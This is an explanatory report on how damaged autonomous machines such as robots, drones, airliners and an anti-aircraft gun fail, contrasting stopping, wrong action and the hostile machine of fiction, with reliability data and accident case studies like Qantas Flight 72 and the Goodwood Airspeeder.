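# How damaged autonomous machines fail: stopping, acting wrongly, and the rogue machine of fiction

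## What it means for a machine to fail

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Delivery robots, driverless cars, drones and space probes are all autonomous machines, and all have parts that can wear out, shake loose, overheat or suffer radiation damage. This report examines what such machines do after a part fails.

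People expect damaged autonomous machines to fail in three different ways. Some expect the machine to stop, as a car does when its engine dies. Others expect it to keep running but act wrongly, because its motors still work but it no longer has reliable information. A third expectation, from fiction, is that it will turn hostile and attack the people around it. Each kind of failure calls for different precautions. A machine that stops is mostly a nuisance, except where standing still is dangerous. A machine that acts wrongly needs some means of catching the mistake. A hostile machine would be an opponent, which engineers would have to design against differently than they do for breakdowns.

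### From fault to failure

Nearly every autonomous machine runs a loop of sensing, deciding and moving. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) gives a simple example in a few lines of code. The program reads a sensor, computes a new setting from that reading and the previous adjustments, sends the setting to an actuator (a motor, a valve, a brake), waits, and repeats. A driverless car follows the same order, but its deciding step is far more complex. Because each pass starts from a new reading, one bad sensor can cause many wrong movements in a row.

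The vocabulary for what goes wrong comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A **fault** is the cause, such as a broken wire, a flipped bit in memory or a bent sensor. An **error** is the wrong value or condition that the fault produces inside the system. A **failure** occurs when the system's outward behaviour departs from what it should do. Avižienis and colleagues also count programming mistakes and sabotage as faults, but the narrower sense of a defect or damage in a part is more useful for discussing damaged machines. In a 2015 message to a system-safety mailing list, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, Ladkin still found the taxonomy useful and named the vocabulary of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, as the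 main alternative.

The chain from fault to failure can stop at any step. A fault may lie dormant for years until some input activates it. An error in memory may have no effect because the program never reads it again or overwrites it, or because a spare part supplies the right value instead. A failure in one part can also be a fault in the system that depends on it. When a sensor fails, the controller that relies on it has a fault, and if the controller then fails, that is a fault in the whole robot.

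Failures of the whole machine take several forms:

- In a **halt**, the machine ceases to act.
- In **wrong action**, it keeps acting but does the wrong thing, steadily or erratically.
- **Erratic behaviour** is wrong action that changes in ways an observer cannot predict.
- In **degraded operation**, the machine carries on with its task, but worse: more slowly, say, or with some functions missing.

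*Few common failure cases in mobile robots* (Parasuraman, 2015) collects incidents from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and from other researchers. Its short list includes most of these forms of failure. A small research robot stopped just before a demonstration when its onboard computer overheated in a warm conference room. In a case of degraded operation, an inspection train for the Large Hadron Collider kept running with a motor fault but drew twice as much power going forward as going backward. In a case of wrong action, a joystick failed abruptly, perhaps because of a low battery, and the value it sent to signal the fault happened to equal the command for reverse, so the robot drove in the opposite direction from the one its operator intended. These anecdotes don't show how often each form occurs.

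Avižienis and colleagues define a halt as the output becoming constant, which is a fair description of stopping for a computer on a desk. But if a robot's motor controller sticks at "forward, half power", it has halted in their sense while the robot keeps rolling, so a halt in one part can make the whole machine act wrongly.

### Two idealised extremes

Computer scientists have bracketed the range of possible behaviour with two models, one very well-behaved and one as bad as can be.

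*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) defines a fail-stop processor as one that halts automatically in response to any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside. A year later, Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* divided this definition into three requirements. The processor must halt instead of passing on a wrong result, every other processor must be able to detect that it has halted, and part of its memory must survive so that the others can read it and take over its work.

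Schneider wrote that no real processor meets these requirements and that most are "not even good approximations". A perfect version is impossible with finite hardware, because enough simultaneous failures could disable every error detector. He could, however, build a version that works for up to *k* failures. It runs the same program on *k* + 1 processors and keeps the protected memory in 2*k* + 1 copies. Whenever the program writes to that memory, the copies compare the requests and trigger a halt if the requests disagree. Handling a single failure therefore takes two processors running the program and three copies of the memory. Even in theory, engineers have to add extra hardware to make a machine stop reliably.

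The Byzantine fault is at the other end. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) allows a faulty part to output anything, including different values to different receivers. The paper illustrates the problem with generals of the Byzantine army who surround a city, can communicate only by messenger, and must agree whether to attack or retreat, while some of them may be traitors.

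With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor defeats every scheme. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports that his own order was to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the commander sent two different orders or the second lieutenant is lying. He must attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant reasons the same way and retreats, so two loyal officers do opposite things. In general, coping with *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 generals, unless the messages carry unforgeable signatures.

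A failing sensor can put a marginal voltage on a wire, which one processor reads as a 0 and another as a 1. If the two processors drive the left and right wheels of a robot, the robot may swerve.

The Byzantine model covers malice because it covers every kind of behavior, but it does not predict that broken parts will act maliciously as the hostile machines of fiction do. Lamport later explained that he presented the problem as a story about traitors because stories attract attention. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" treats "random malfunction" and "malicious intelligence" as separate cases when it discusses forged signatures. A broken processor could produce a valid signature only by luck, so simple arithmetic with a secret number is enough protection. The paper's example of the malicious case is a working processor operated by a human saboteur, and guarding against that requires real cryptography.

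Which failures a designer guards against depends partly on money, because guarding against more kinds takes more computers. Suppose several computers all receive the same inputs and the system must survive *t* failures. In the 1990 tutorial, Schneider calculates that *t* + 1 computers are enough if each one either works or stops (fail-stop), because any output that appears is correct. If a failed computer may output anything (Byzantine), the system needs 2*t* + 1 computers and a majority vote. He thought the fail-stop assumption was sufficient for most applications and the Byzantine one prudent where lives are at stake, though he called his evidence that Byzantine failures occur in practice "anecdotal". Designers of flight computers had already taken the cautious approach. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* (1978) describes a computer designed without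 assumptions about how a unit fails, on the grounds that chips of the time could fail in complex and very subtle ways. These failures no longer fitted the older models, in which a single line sticks at one or at zero.

### One wheel sensor, three ways to break

The same part can cause quite different failures. In an invented example, a delivery robot should travel at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, but its motor could drive it at up to 4. A sensor on one wheel detects the teeth of a metal ring as they pass, and a circuit counts them and sends a speed reading to the speed controller many times a second.

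The controller subtracts the reading from the target speed and calls the result *e*. Its command to the motor is

command = *K*₁ × *e* + *K*₂ × (the running total of *e* over time),

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are fixed positive numbers. The first term reacts to the present gap. The second keeps growing for as long as any gap remains, which is how the robot holds its speed on a hill. This is an ordinary design. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, quote a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID control, the family to which this rule belongs.

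**The sensor goes dead.** A wire breaks between the sensor and the counter, so the counter detects no teeth and reports a speed of zero. Whatever the robot does, *e* stays at 1.5. The running total climbs without limit, and the command rises until the motor is at full power. The robot accelerates to 4 metres per second, the fastest of the three, although a dead sensor sounds like the fault most likely to stop a machine.

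**The reading freezes.** The counting circuit hangs, and the controller keeps using the last value. If that value was exactly 1.5, *e* is zero and the command stays constant, so the robot runs normally on flat ground, slows going uphill and speeds up going downhill. If it was 1.4, *e* is stuck at 0.1 and the command rises slowly, at a fifteenth of the rate in the dead-sensor case. If it was 1.6, the command falls slowly until the robot comes to rest. If someone orders a stop, the target drops to zero but the reading stays at about 1.5, so the controller keeps braking after the robot has stopped and sends it backwards if the drive has a reverse.

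**The sensor reads half the true speed** because it now registers only every second tooth. The controller raises the command until the reading equals the target, so the robot settles at a true speed of 3 metres per second, twice the target. The value of *e* is zero, the motor runs smoothly, and all the robot's internal readings look normal. But the robot has four times the kinetic energy its designers planned for, and with the same brakes it needs four times the distance to stop.

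All three are cases of a machine acting wrongly, and mostly in a steady way. Erratic behaviour requires a fault that comes and goes. For example, a loose connector that lost and regained contact with every bump in the pavement would make the robot repeatedly speed up and slow down.

To make the robot stop when any of these faults occurs, the designer needs a check that detects the fault and a way to cut the motor's power and apply a brake. Three checks are common sense. The counter can number each reading in sequence, and the controller can cut power if the number stops advancing. This is a form of time-out, which Lamport and colleagues point out is the only way to detect a missing message. The controller can also check whether the motor is working hard while the reported speed stays near zero. Or the robot can carry a second sensor on another wheel and compare the two readings.

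| Check | Dead (reads zero) | Frozen | Reads half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running number must advance | Misses it: the zeros are fresh | Catches it almost at once | Misses it |
| High effort, near-zero speed | Catches it | Misses it, unless the frozen value is near zero | Misses it |
| Comparison with a second sensor | Catches it | Catches it once the true speed changes | Catches it |

The half-speed reading passes both of the simple checks because it is recent, changing and plausible. Exposing it takes an independent measurement. If two sensors disagree, the controller can't tell which one is right, so the sensible response is to halt. With three, it can follow the majority and keep going. The share of dangerous faults that a machine's own checks detect is called its diagnostic coverage. Whether a robot stops or runs away depends on this coverage at least as much as on what broke.

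### Damage, design error and wrong goal

Suppose a bystander sees the delivery robot pass at 3 metres per second. A damaged sensor would explain that speed, but so would two other causes.

The first is a design error. A programmer enters the wheel's circumference as half its real size, and every reading comes out at half the true speed. Replacing the sensor does not help, because nothing has broken, and every robot of that model has the same problem. The second sensor cannot reveal the error, because the software converts both readings with the same wrong number. Avižienis and colleagues call such cases common-mode failures. Parasuraman's list includes a real design error. A laser scanner was working properly but gave false distances off black paint and water, as such scanners do. The path-planning program made no allowance for this, and the robot behaved in ways nobody wanted.

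The other explanation is a wrong goal. For example, an operator might set the target speed to 3 metres per second on a crowded pavement. The sensors and controller work correctly, and the robot does exactly what the instruction requires. Comparing the sensors will not reveal the error, because their readings are all correct. Only a separately set limit, such as a maximum speed near pedestrians, would restrain the robot. The closest category in the 2004 taxonomy is the specification fault, in which a system meets its written specification but the result is still unacceptable to its users, who may recognise the problem only after the harm has happened.

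These cases are easy to confuse because they can cause identical harm, but they need different fixes and provide different evidence about hostility. A hostile machine has the goal of harming someone. In the wheel example, damage changes a reading, while the target stays at 1.5 throughout. The taxonomy does include a class of malicious faults, but the malice is that of people who plant a virus or break into a system. Avižienis and colleagues mention HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of unexpected properties that might emerge once systems grow too complex to understand, without attributing its behavior to a broken part. An intact machine that pursues a harmful goal is therefore weak evidence about what damage does. When a damaged machine injures someone, the injury is also weak evidence that the machine had such a goal.

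## The case that damaged machines mostly stop

One reason to expect a damaged machine to stop is that it needs several parts working together to move. A delivery robot, for example, can cross a pavement only while its battery, computer, sensors and motors all work. Damage to any of them takes an ability away, and it is hard to think of a broken part that would give the robot a new skill.

In what reliability engineers call a series system, the whole works only if every part works. Suppose a robot has fifty essential parts and each has a 99% chance of lasting the day, independently of the others. The chance that all fifty last is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the robot has about a 39% chance of breaking down that day, even though each part is unlikely to fail.

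That calculation doesn't cover what the robot does after a part fails, which depends on the part. A robot with a flat battery can't move, and a burnt-out motor can't turn a wheel. When the main computer crashes, the motors get no new commands, and designers often have the power cut out in that case. Sensor failures fit the argument worst, since the delivery robot with the broken sensor wire sped up instead of stopping.

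A defender of the argument can reply that even a machine that acts wrongly, like this runaway, usually gets stuck before it goes far. Steering around a parked bicycle might take ten choices between left, right and straight on. That makes 59,049 possible sequences, and only a small share lead past the bicycle. A robot that steers at random will probably hit a wall or a kerb within a few metres and stay there with its wheels turning.

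### A comic version of the argument

Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd and once worked on robots at NASA, reasons the same way in his popular essay *Robot Apocalypse*, which considers what would happen if every existing machine turned on humanity. He expects the revolt to end quickly, with the robots broken down or stuck against walls. "Robots never, ever work right," he writes. Laboratory robots would charge at the door and fall over. Most of those that got out would end up in a nearby bathroom, attacking a paper towel dispenser they had mistaken for a person. Factory robots are strong but fixed in place, so people could walk away from them.

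Other publications reported the essay as good news. Boing Boing's *Howto survive a robot uprising* (2012) called Munroe "rather sanguine", and Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* repeated his prediction.

But Munroe imagines working robots that someone has reprogrammed to attack, not damaged ones, so the essay supports the argument only indirectly. If an intact robot can't get through a doorway, one with a broken part is even less likely to manage it. The joke about doors is also dated. The explain xkcd page *1955*, a guide to one of Munroe's later comics, describes a video in which a robot with an arm opens a door and holds it for a second robot.

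Munroe makes exceptions for cars and military drones. He estimates that about ten million cars are moving on American roads at any moment, and he thinks the people in them would be in real danger. Military drones would also be dangerous until they ran out of fuel and missiles. These machines already have speed or weapons, so they need very little skill to do harm. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 27 metres in two seconds, which is far enough to cross into the opposite lane or onto the pavement. Random damage may well leave a machine unable to do anything useful, but it could still hurt someone. His argument is therefore much stronger for a slow robot in a corridor than for a vehicle in traffic.

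### What Carlson and Murphy counted

Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy of the University of South Florida collected some of the first systematic records of robot breakdowns. They studied ground robots for military use and urban search and rescue, and published four overlapping analyses between 2003 and 2005.

*Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) used two years of records from thirteen robots. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended this to three years and fifteen robots. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson's 2004 master's thesis, classified 44 example failures from thirteen studies. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), eight of them field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base.

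The main measure in all four is the mean time between failures, the average time a robot works before something goes wrong. Two also give availability, the share of time a robot is fit for use. "Effectors" are the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, such as tracks, motors and arms.

| Analysis | Mean time between failures | Availability | Main sources of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
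| Carlson and Murphy, 2003 | 8 hours | Under 50% | For field robots, the platform itself (42%); control system (29%) |
| Carlson and colleagues, 2004 | 24 hours | 54% | Control system (32%), then the mechanical platform |
| Carlson, 2004 | 6 to 20 hours | Not given | Effectors and control system |
| Carlson and Murphy, 2005 | 6 to 20 hours | Not given | Effectors (50%) in one study, control system (54%) in another |

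The 2005 article includes two years of regular use of thirteen robots, which appears to be the 2003 dataset, so these rows are not four independent confirmations.

Still, the robots were clearly unreliable. If failures arrived at a constant average rate, a robot averaging 6 hours between failures would have a 72% chance of completing a two-hour job without one, and a robot averaging 20 hours would have a 90% chance. Over a twelve-hour shift, the chances would fall to 14% and 55%. But Carlson and colleagues found that the time between real failures varied so widely that the averages predict future failures poorly. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability*, a report from Carnegie Mellon University, addresses part of this problem with a method that lets the failure rate change with operating conditions.

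The robots spent a lot of time out of service. By the usual formula, a mean of 24 hours between failures and an availability of 54% imply about 20 hours out of service per failure. Many of the repairs were simple, however. In two of the studies that Carlson examined, people could fix two-thirds of the failures in the field. According to the engineering website EmbeddedRelated, the follow-up paper defines a field repair as one that is possible in favourable conditions with the equipment that normally travels with the robot.

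### The 94% figure

The thesis reports that in one of its source studies, 94% of failures suspended the robot's task until someone had completed the repair. This looks like direct evidence that damaged robots stop.

A task can be suspended even when the robot can still move. Suppose a robot starts veering left because one of its motors has weakened. The operator lets go of the joystick, carries the robot back and replaces the motor. The case counts towards the 94% because the task stopped until the repair, even though the robot never stopped by itself. A robot whose battery died would count in the same way. The figure is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of halts in that study, and the true share could be far lower.

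*Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* quotes a definition of failure, apparently from the 2005 article, as the "inability of the robot or the equipment used with the robot to function normally". This covers both a robot that won't move and one that won't stop, so it doesn't separate stopping from acting wrongly either.

Carlson and Murphy put unstable control systems first in their list of common problems, and "unstable" has two possible meanings here. Control engineers call a system unstable when its corrections make errors grow. If a robot is 1 degree off course and always steers back by two and a half times its error, it ends up 1.5 degrees off on the other side, then 2.25 degrees off on the first side. This robot is acting wrongly, since it keeps moving and swings more widely each time. But people also call a computer unstable when it keeps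 crashing, and a robot with such a computer would often just halt. Control systems caused more than half the failures in one study, so the choice of meaning could considerably change how many failures count as stopping.

The records also come largely from robots under remote control, which makes them an imperfect guide to autonomous machines. A person watching the robot's camera can stop it soon after it starts to misbehave, so the wrong action may last only seconds and be recorded as a breakdown. Carlson and Murphy list two problems with the radio link, short wireless range and too little bandwidth for video, among the common causes of failure. A remotely controlled robot that loses its link loses the person who makes its decisions, while an autonomous robot makes its decisions on board and can keep driving.

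### Rubble, cables and radiation

The World Trade Center response, one of the ten studies in the 2005 article, shows in more detail what stopped robots in the field. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes how teams sent small robots into the rubble after the attack of 11 September 2001, the first known use of robots in urban search and rescue. People steered all of them. Paper filled most of the gaps in the rubble, and the robots often sank so deep into it that they could neither see nor climb back on top. On average, something blocked the camera for 18% of each run. In a damaged building nearby, one robot could not get all the way up a staircase because the sprinklers had covered the stairs with mud.

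Most of this trouble came from ground that was too difficult for robots working as their makers intended, not from damage. Murphy still judges that the robots did all their tasks well. Her account supports Munroe's remark about robots getting stuck, but it includes little about what happens when parts break.

A runaway would also have been hard to notice there. The two models the teams used most were about the size of a shoebox, weighed 4.5 kilograms and had a top speed of 7.6 centimetres per second. If a fault had sent one off at full speed in the wrong direction, it would have covered less than five metres in a minute, inside a narrow tunnel and at the end of a cable.

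The cable carried both the robot's commands and its power. Cutting such a cable removes both at once, which makes it a very clear case of stopping. A cable can also stop an undamaged robot. Rajan, Nagendran and colleagues point out in *Tether Monitoring for Entanglement Detection, Disentanglement and Localisation of Autonomous Robots* that cables can get tangled in cluttered places, which immobilises the robot and ends its mission. Even the one wireless model in the rubble went in on a safety rope, which Murphy says had all the disadvantages of a cable.

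Even without rubble, robots of that period stopped easily. *Ground drones falling apart* (2003), citing a report in *National Defense* magazine, gives an 80% failure rate for a 30-pound military robot meant to detect chemical and biological agents. In trials, its batteries lasted an hour and a half, cold and rain stopped it, and any vibration was ruinous.

Radiation from a nuclear accident harms electronics in two main ways. A large total dose gradually degrades transistors until circuits stop working, which fits the argument that damage removes ability. A single particle can also flip a bit in memory without damaging the hardware, and the computer then keeps running with a wrong value. A robot near a melted reactor core faces both kinds of harm, along with debris, water and snagged cables.

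The robots that died at Fukushima after the 2011 disaster are a well-known example of machines that stopped working. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, it took six years of failures before engineers had a robot, the Little Sunfish, that could reach one of the three damaged reactor cores and look for the fuel. The publication describes the earlier machines as a graveyard of "melted" robots, which is a journalist's image rather than a finding about why each one failed.

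This kind of evidence is also biased toward faults that stop the robot. A robot that stops working inside a reactor building stays there, and people remember it. If another robot turned the wrong way because of a bad reading and its operator then drove it out, it would leave no wreck. Fukushima is good evidence that harsh places can stop robots, but a count of wrecks can't show what share of faults made a robot stop.

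### Broken connections that caused movement

The clearest counterexamples from this period involve SWORDS, an armed ground robot that the US Army sent to Iraq. In 2008, Kevin Fahey, the Army's programme manager, said the robot's gun had started moving when nobody intended it to. Cynthia Black, the spokesperson for the manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story an "urban legend" in Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008). But she confirmed three cases of movement without a command, all before the robot passed a safety certification in 2006.

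One case involved a loose wire and another a broken solder joint. Ordinary, random defects like these should only make a robot less able to act, yet in both cases it moved. This can happen, for example, when a motor controller reads its command as a voltage, with the middle of the range meaning "stop". If the wire comes loose, the voltage may drift to one end of the range, which the controller treats as an order to run at full speed. Foster-Miller responded by adding redundant wiring to every circuit and soldering every connection twice.

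Three cases are too few to establish how common such movement was, and the details come from a company that had a reason to play them down. But the cases show that a broken connection can start a motor as well as stop one.

In the third case, testers left the robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours. Black told Danger Room that when the motor began to overheat, the robot switched it off. Gizmodo, reporting the same company's account, says the motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down the hill. In both versions the motor stopped and the robot moved, because it needed a running motor or a brake to stay in place on a slope that steep.

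## The case that damaged machines keep acting on wrong information

A broken connection can start a motor only if the motor, its power supply and its controller still work. The case for wrong action depends on this kind of partial damage, in which many working parts keep the machine moving while one faulty part makes it move wrongly.

### Safety as a problem of control

The fullest version of the argument comes from system safety, an approach to preventing accidents. Aerospace engineers created it in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles, according to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, is one of the field's leading figures.

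In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson contrasts her view with the traditional approach, which treats an accident as the end of a chain of failures. Engineers using that approach try to stop each part from failing, or to put barriers between one failure and the next. They use backup parts, safety margins and interlocks, which are devices that block an action until certain conditions hold. They also tend to write safety requirements as probabilities. In one of her examples, an aircraft may brake all its wheels by mistake, when it is already going too fast to abandon the takeoff, on fewer than five flights in a billion.

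Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, wants engineers to shift their effort from making parts more reliable to enforcing safe behaviour in the whole system, largely because of software, which she links to new causes of accidents. Software doesn't wear out or crack, and a program carries out the same instructions every time, whether or not they suit the situation. On this view, accidents involving software usually start with flawed requirements. The people who specified the program assumed something false about the machine or left out a situation it would meet. The program can then meet its specification while the machine is unsafe, and making the program more reliable doesn't help because the error is in the requirements.

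This argument is about design errors, and it holds even if nothing has broken. It extends to damaged machines because a broken sensor creates a situation that the designers may not have planned for, and the program applies its ordinary rule to a false reading. The delivery robot that measured half its true speed is a simple example, because nothing in its readings gave it a reason to stop. On this account, the most worrying failures are those in which every part still seems to work, because they are less obvious than a dead computer.

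Investigators have traced a few accidents closely enough to check this step by step.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it dived twice without warning. The first dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The dives injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the trouble to one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* explains that each unit has one part that calculates quantities such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), and another that measures the aircraft's acceleration and position. All three units send data to the flight control computers.

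About two minutes before the first dive, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes. Its processor was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another, so the unit could send an altitude as an angle, for example. It marked these false angles as valid.

The flight computers compared the angles from all three units and, when the three agreed, used the average of the first two. If the angle from unit 1 or unit 2 differed greatly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This rule worked very well for most bad readings. But if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers were returning to live readings, they could accept it as valid.

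When the angle of attack is too high, the wing is close to losing its lift, and the correct response is to lower the nose. The computers lowered the nose, but the high angle existed only in the data. Their command lasted less than two seconds. The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below level, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before he returned it to its assigned height. Less than three minutes later, the nose dropped again, to 3.5 degrees below level, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

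Several safeguards might have prevented this, and each missed it for its own reason:

- The unit tested itself for almost every potential fault, but none of its tests looked for this one. It did flag the data from its inertial part as invalid, and the crew saw a warning about that part. They got no such warning about the air data.
- The crew received a stream of other alerts, including warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and warnings that it was flying too fast. Before the first dive, none of the messages pointed to a problem with the flight controls.
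- When Airbus developed the control system in 1991 and 1992, its engineers used peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations. None of these exposed the gap in the rule.

The captain saw the airspeed and altitude on his display jumping about, compared them with the first officer's display and the standby instruments, and flew by those instead. But the flight computers kept receiving the spikes in the data.

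The accident needed both the fault that caused the spikes and a design error, a gap in the rule that let the computers act on them. It also suggests that three sensors are not always enough, since the aircraft had three units and two of them worked normally throughout. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper that draws on Leveson's work, argues that the most effective ways to remove hazards do not rely on redundancy. Its suggestions include monitoring, interlocks and cutting unnecessary complexity.

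Nobody found out what triggered the spikes. The investigators examined software bugs, hardware faults, vibration, temperature and radio interference, and considered each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere may have struck a chip, but they had too little evidence to decide. Restarting the unit restored it to normal. Airbus could still fix the aircraft, because a better rule for handling spikes works whatever causes them.

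The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are better known and were far deadlier. In both, the flight-control software acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor, whose false readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly. The A330's computers at least checked three sources against one another.

### The Airspeeder

The Airspeeder drone flew for about seven minutes on 4 July 2019, but its pilot had control for only the first minute. Alauda, an Australian company, had built the 95-kilogram, four-propeller machine as a three-quarter-size version of a planned racing aircraft. Around 200 guests had come to watch it at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) published the official account, *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II*, in 2021.

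About 65 seconds after takeoff, the radio link between the pilot and the drone failed. The investigators thought the most likely cause was interference or a failure in the onboard control system, but the drone carried no flight recorder and they could not confirm the cause.

Alauda had designed the onboard controller to respond to a lost link by freezing the throttle at its last setting and levelling the drone, which would keep it stable while the pilot tried to reconnect. But the link failed as the drone was starting a climbing turn, so the throttle stayed high. Once the drone had levelled itself, it went straight up, initially at about 2,000 feet a minute.

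The colleague beside the pilot tried the kill switch, but the switch, a laptop with its own radio link to the drone, had no effect. The drone climbed for more than four minutes to roughly 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. Then its battery ran down and it fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses, injuring nobody. It hit the ground with about 24,800 joules of energy, some 300 times the impact energy at which European rules for small drones forbid deliberate flight over bystanders.

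To stop the motors, the kill switch had to receive a signal and open a relay that supplied power to the flight controller. If the switch lost power or broke, the relay stayed closed and the drone kept flying. Alauda wired it this way so that a faulty switch would not bring down a working drone. The switch also sent nothing back to the ground, so it could fail after takeoff without anyone knowing. The team had checked the signal strength of the main radio link around the flying area, but not that of the switch.

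The electronics were also fragile. They came from another Airspeeder that had landed hard the day before, and nobody inspected them in detail before the next flight. When investigators examined the switch after the crash, its relay and a power lead had come off the circuit board. After they reattached both, the switch worked in every test. These findings don't show whether something broke in the air, the radio signal never arrived, or the parts came off on impact.

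Alauda listed radio failure as a potential catastrophe in its safety documents, but rated it improbable and relied partly on the kill switch to deal with it. The documents did not cover what would happen if the switch failed too. Alauda also wrote that a drone without pilot input would gradually lose height and crash-land, but the AAIB pointed out that this was true only once the battery was flat. The AAIB considered that a switch that cut the power automatically when the radio link failed would have been safer, because a drone flying over the empty display area would have dropped inside it.

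The Goodwood drone accident fits Leveson's argument better than the Qantas accident does. The drone's flight controller apparently did what its designers had planned for a lost link, and the plan was bad. The fault may even have been outside the drone, in a crowded radio band. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson also argues that explanations of accidents should go beyond blame and include social and organisational causes. Goodwood had many, including the decision by the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, to approve the flight without inspecting the drone or meeting the people who had built it.

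How long a machine can keep acting after it loses contact depends largely on how much energy it carries. The Airspeeder's battery lasted eight minutes at most. The AAIB also mentions a 25-kilogram experimental aircraft that flew off over Latvia in May 2020 with enough fuel for 90 hours. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport during the search, and the aircraft was found in a tree 13 days later.

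In its first report to the regulator on the Goodwood accident, Alauda claimed that the team had chosen not to use the kill switch because the drone had veered over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed that this was not what had happened, and the company could not establish who had written the report.

### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at Lohatlha, a South African army training centre. Early accounts of this accident were even less reliable. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a "wildly swinging computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised the possibility that a software glitch was to blame for the "berserker". The headline of a MountainRunner blog post, *Robot kills 9,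 injuries 14*, called the gun a robot.

Others doubted the software theory from the start. ITWeb reported that the army was looking into a possible glitch, but its spokesman said the problem was assumed to be mechanical. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's suggested that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning. He called the incident "a very tragic accident" but "not a robot gone out of control".

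Four days after the accident, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a much more ordinary account (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). He said eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, with targets on the ground up to two kilometres away. The crews had set them to manual mode, in which soldiers aim the gun and clamp the barrel in place. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrel within preset boundaries. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way left, towards the other seven, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second.

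News reports of the minister's statement give other figures. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reports eight shells in two seconds, and the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports a burst lasting an eighth of a second. None of these versions comes close to hundreds of shells.

In January 2008 Lekota announced the findings of a military board of inquiry. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that the connection had broken between the lever that selects hand or motor operation and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side. The inquiry's technical committee learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had never told South Africa about it. According to Engelbrecht, the board and the police both concluded that the cause was mechanical, not software or negligence.

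The findings Lekota announced don't explain how the break made the gun turn. One plausible explanation is that the lever pointed to hand operation while the gearbox was still connected to the motor, or became connected when the crew resumed firing. If so, the soldiers, rather than a computer, acted on wrong information. They had good reason to think the gun they were firing was fixed in place.

It's also unclear why nothing stopped the swing. The computerised boundaries didn't apply in manual mode, and Lekota didn't explain why the clamp failed to hold. Richard Young, head of a South African defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops seemed to have been missing. These would have kept the gun from turning beyond a set arc and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. Young was sure there had been negligence, which contradicts the board.

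Outsiders had little way to check which of them was right. The minister's spokesman said in January 2008 that the full report was unlikely to be released, according to the Mail & Guardian. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows that an opposition party was still asking for it under Lekota's successor. The official explanation is more credible than the early headlines, but the public knows it mainly through a summary from the ministry that ran the exercise.

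The gun is weak evidence about autonomous machines because soldiers were aiming and firing it by hand. But it shows that one small broken part can cause sudden, violent movement when the rest of the machine still has power and ammunition.

### Why simple faults look erratic

Only the airliner behaved erratically in the strict sense. The drone held one throttle setting until its battery ran down, and the gun swung once, although all three seemed to the people nearby to go haywire.

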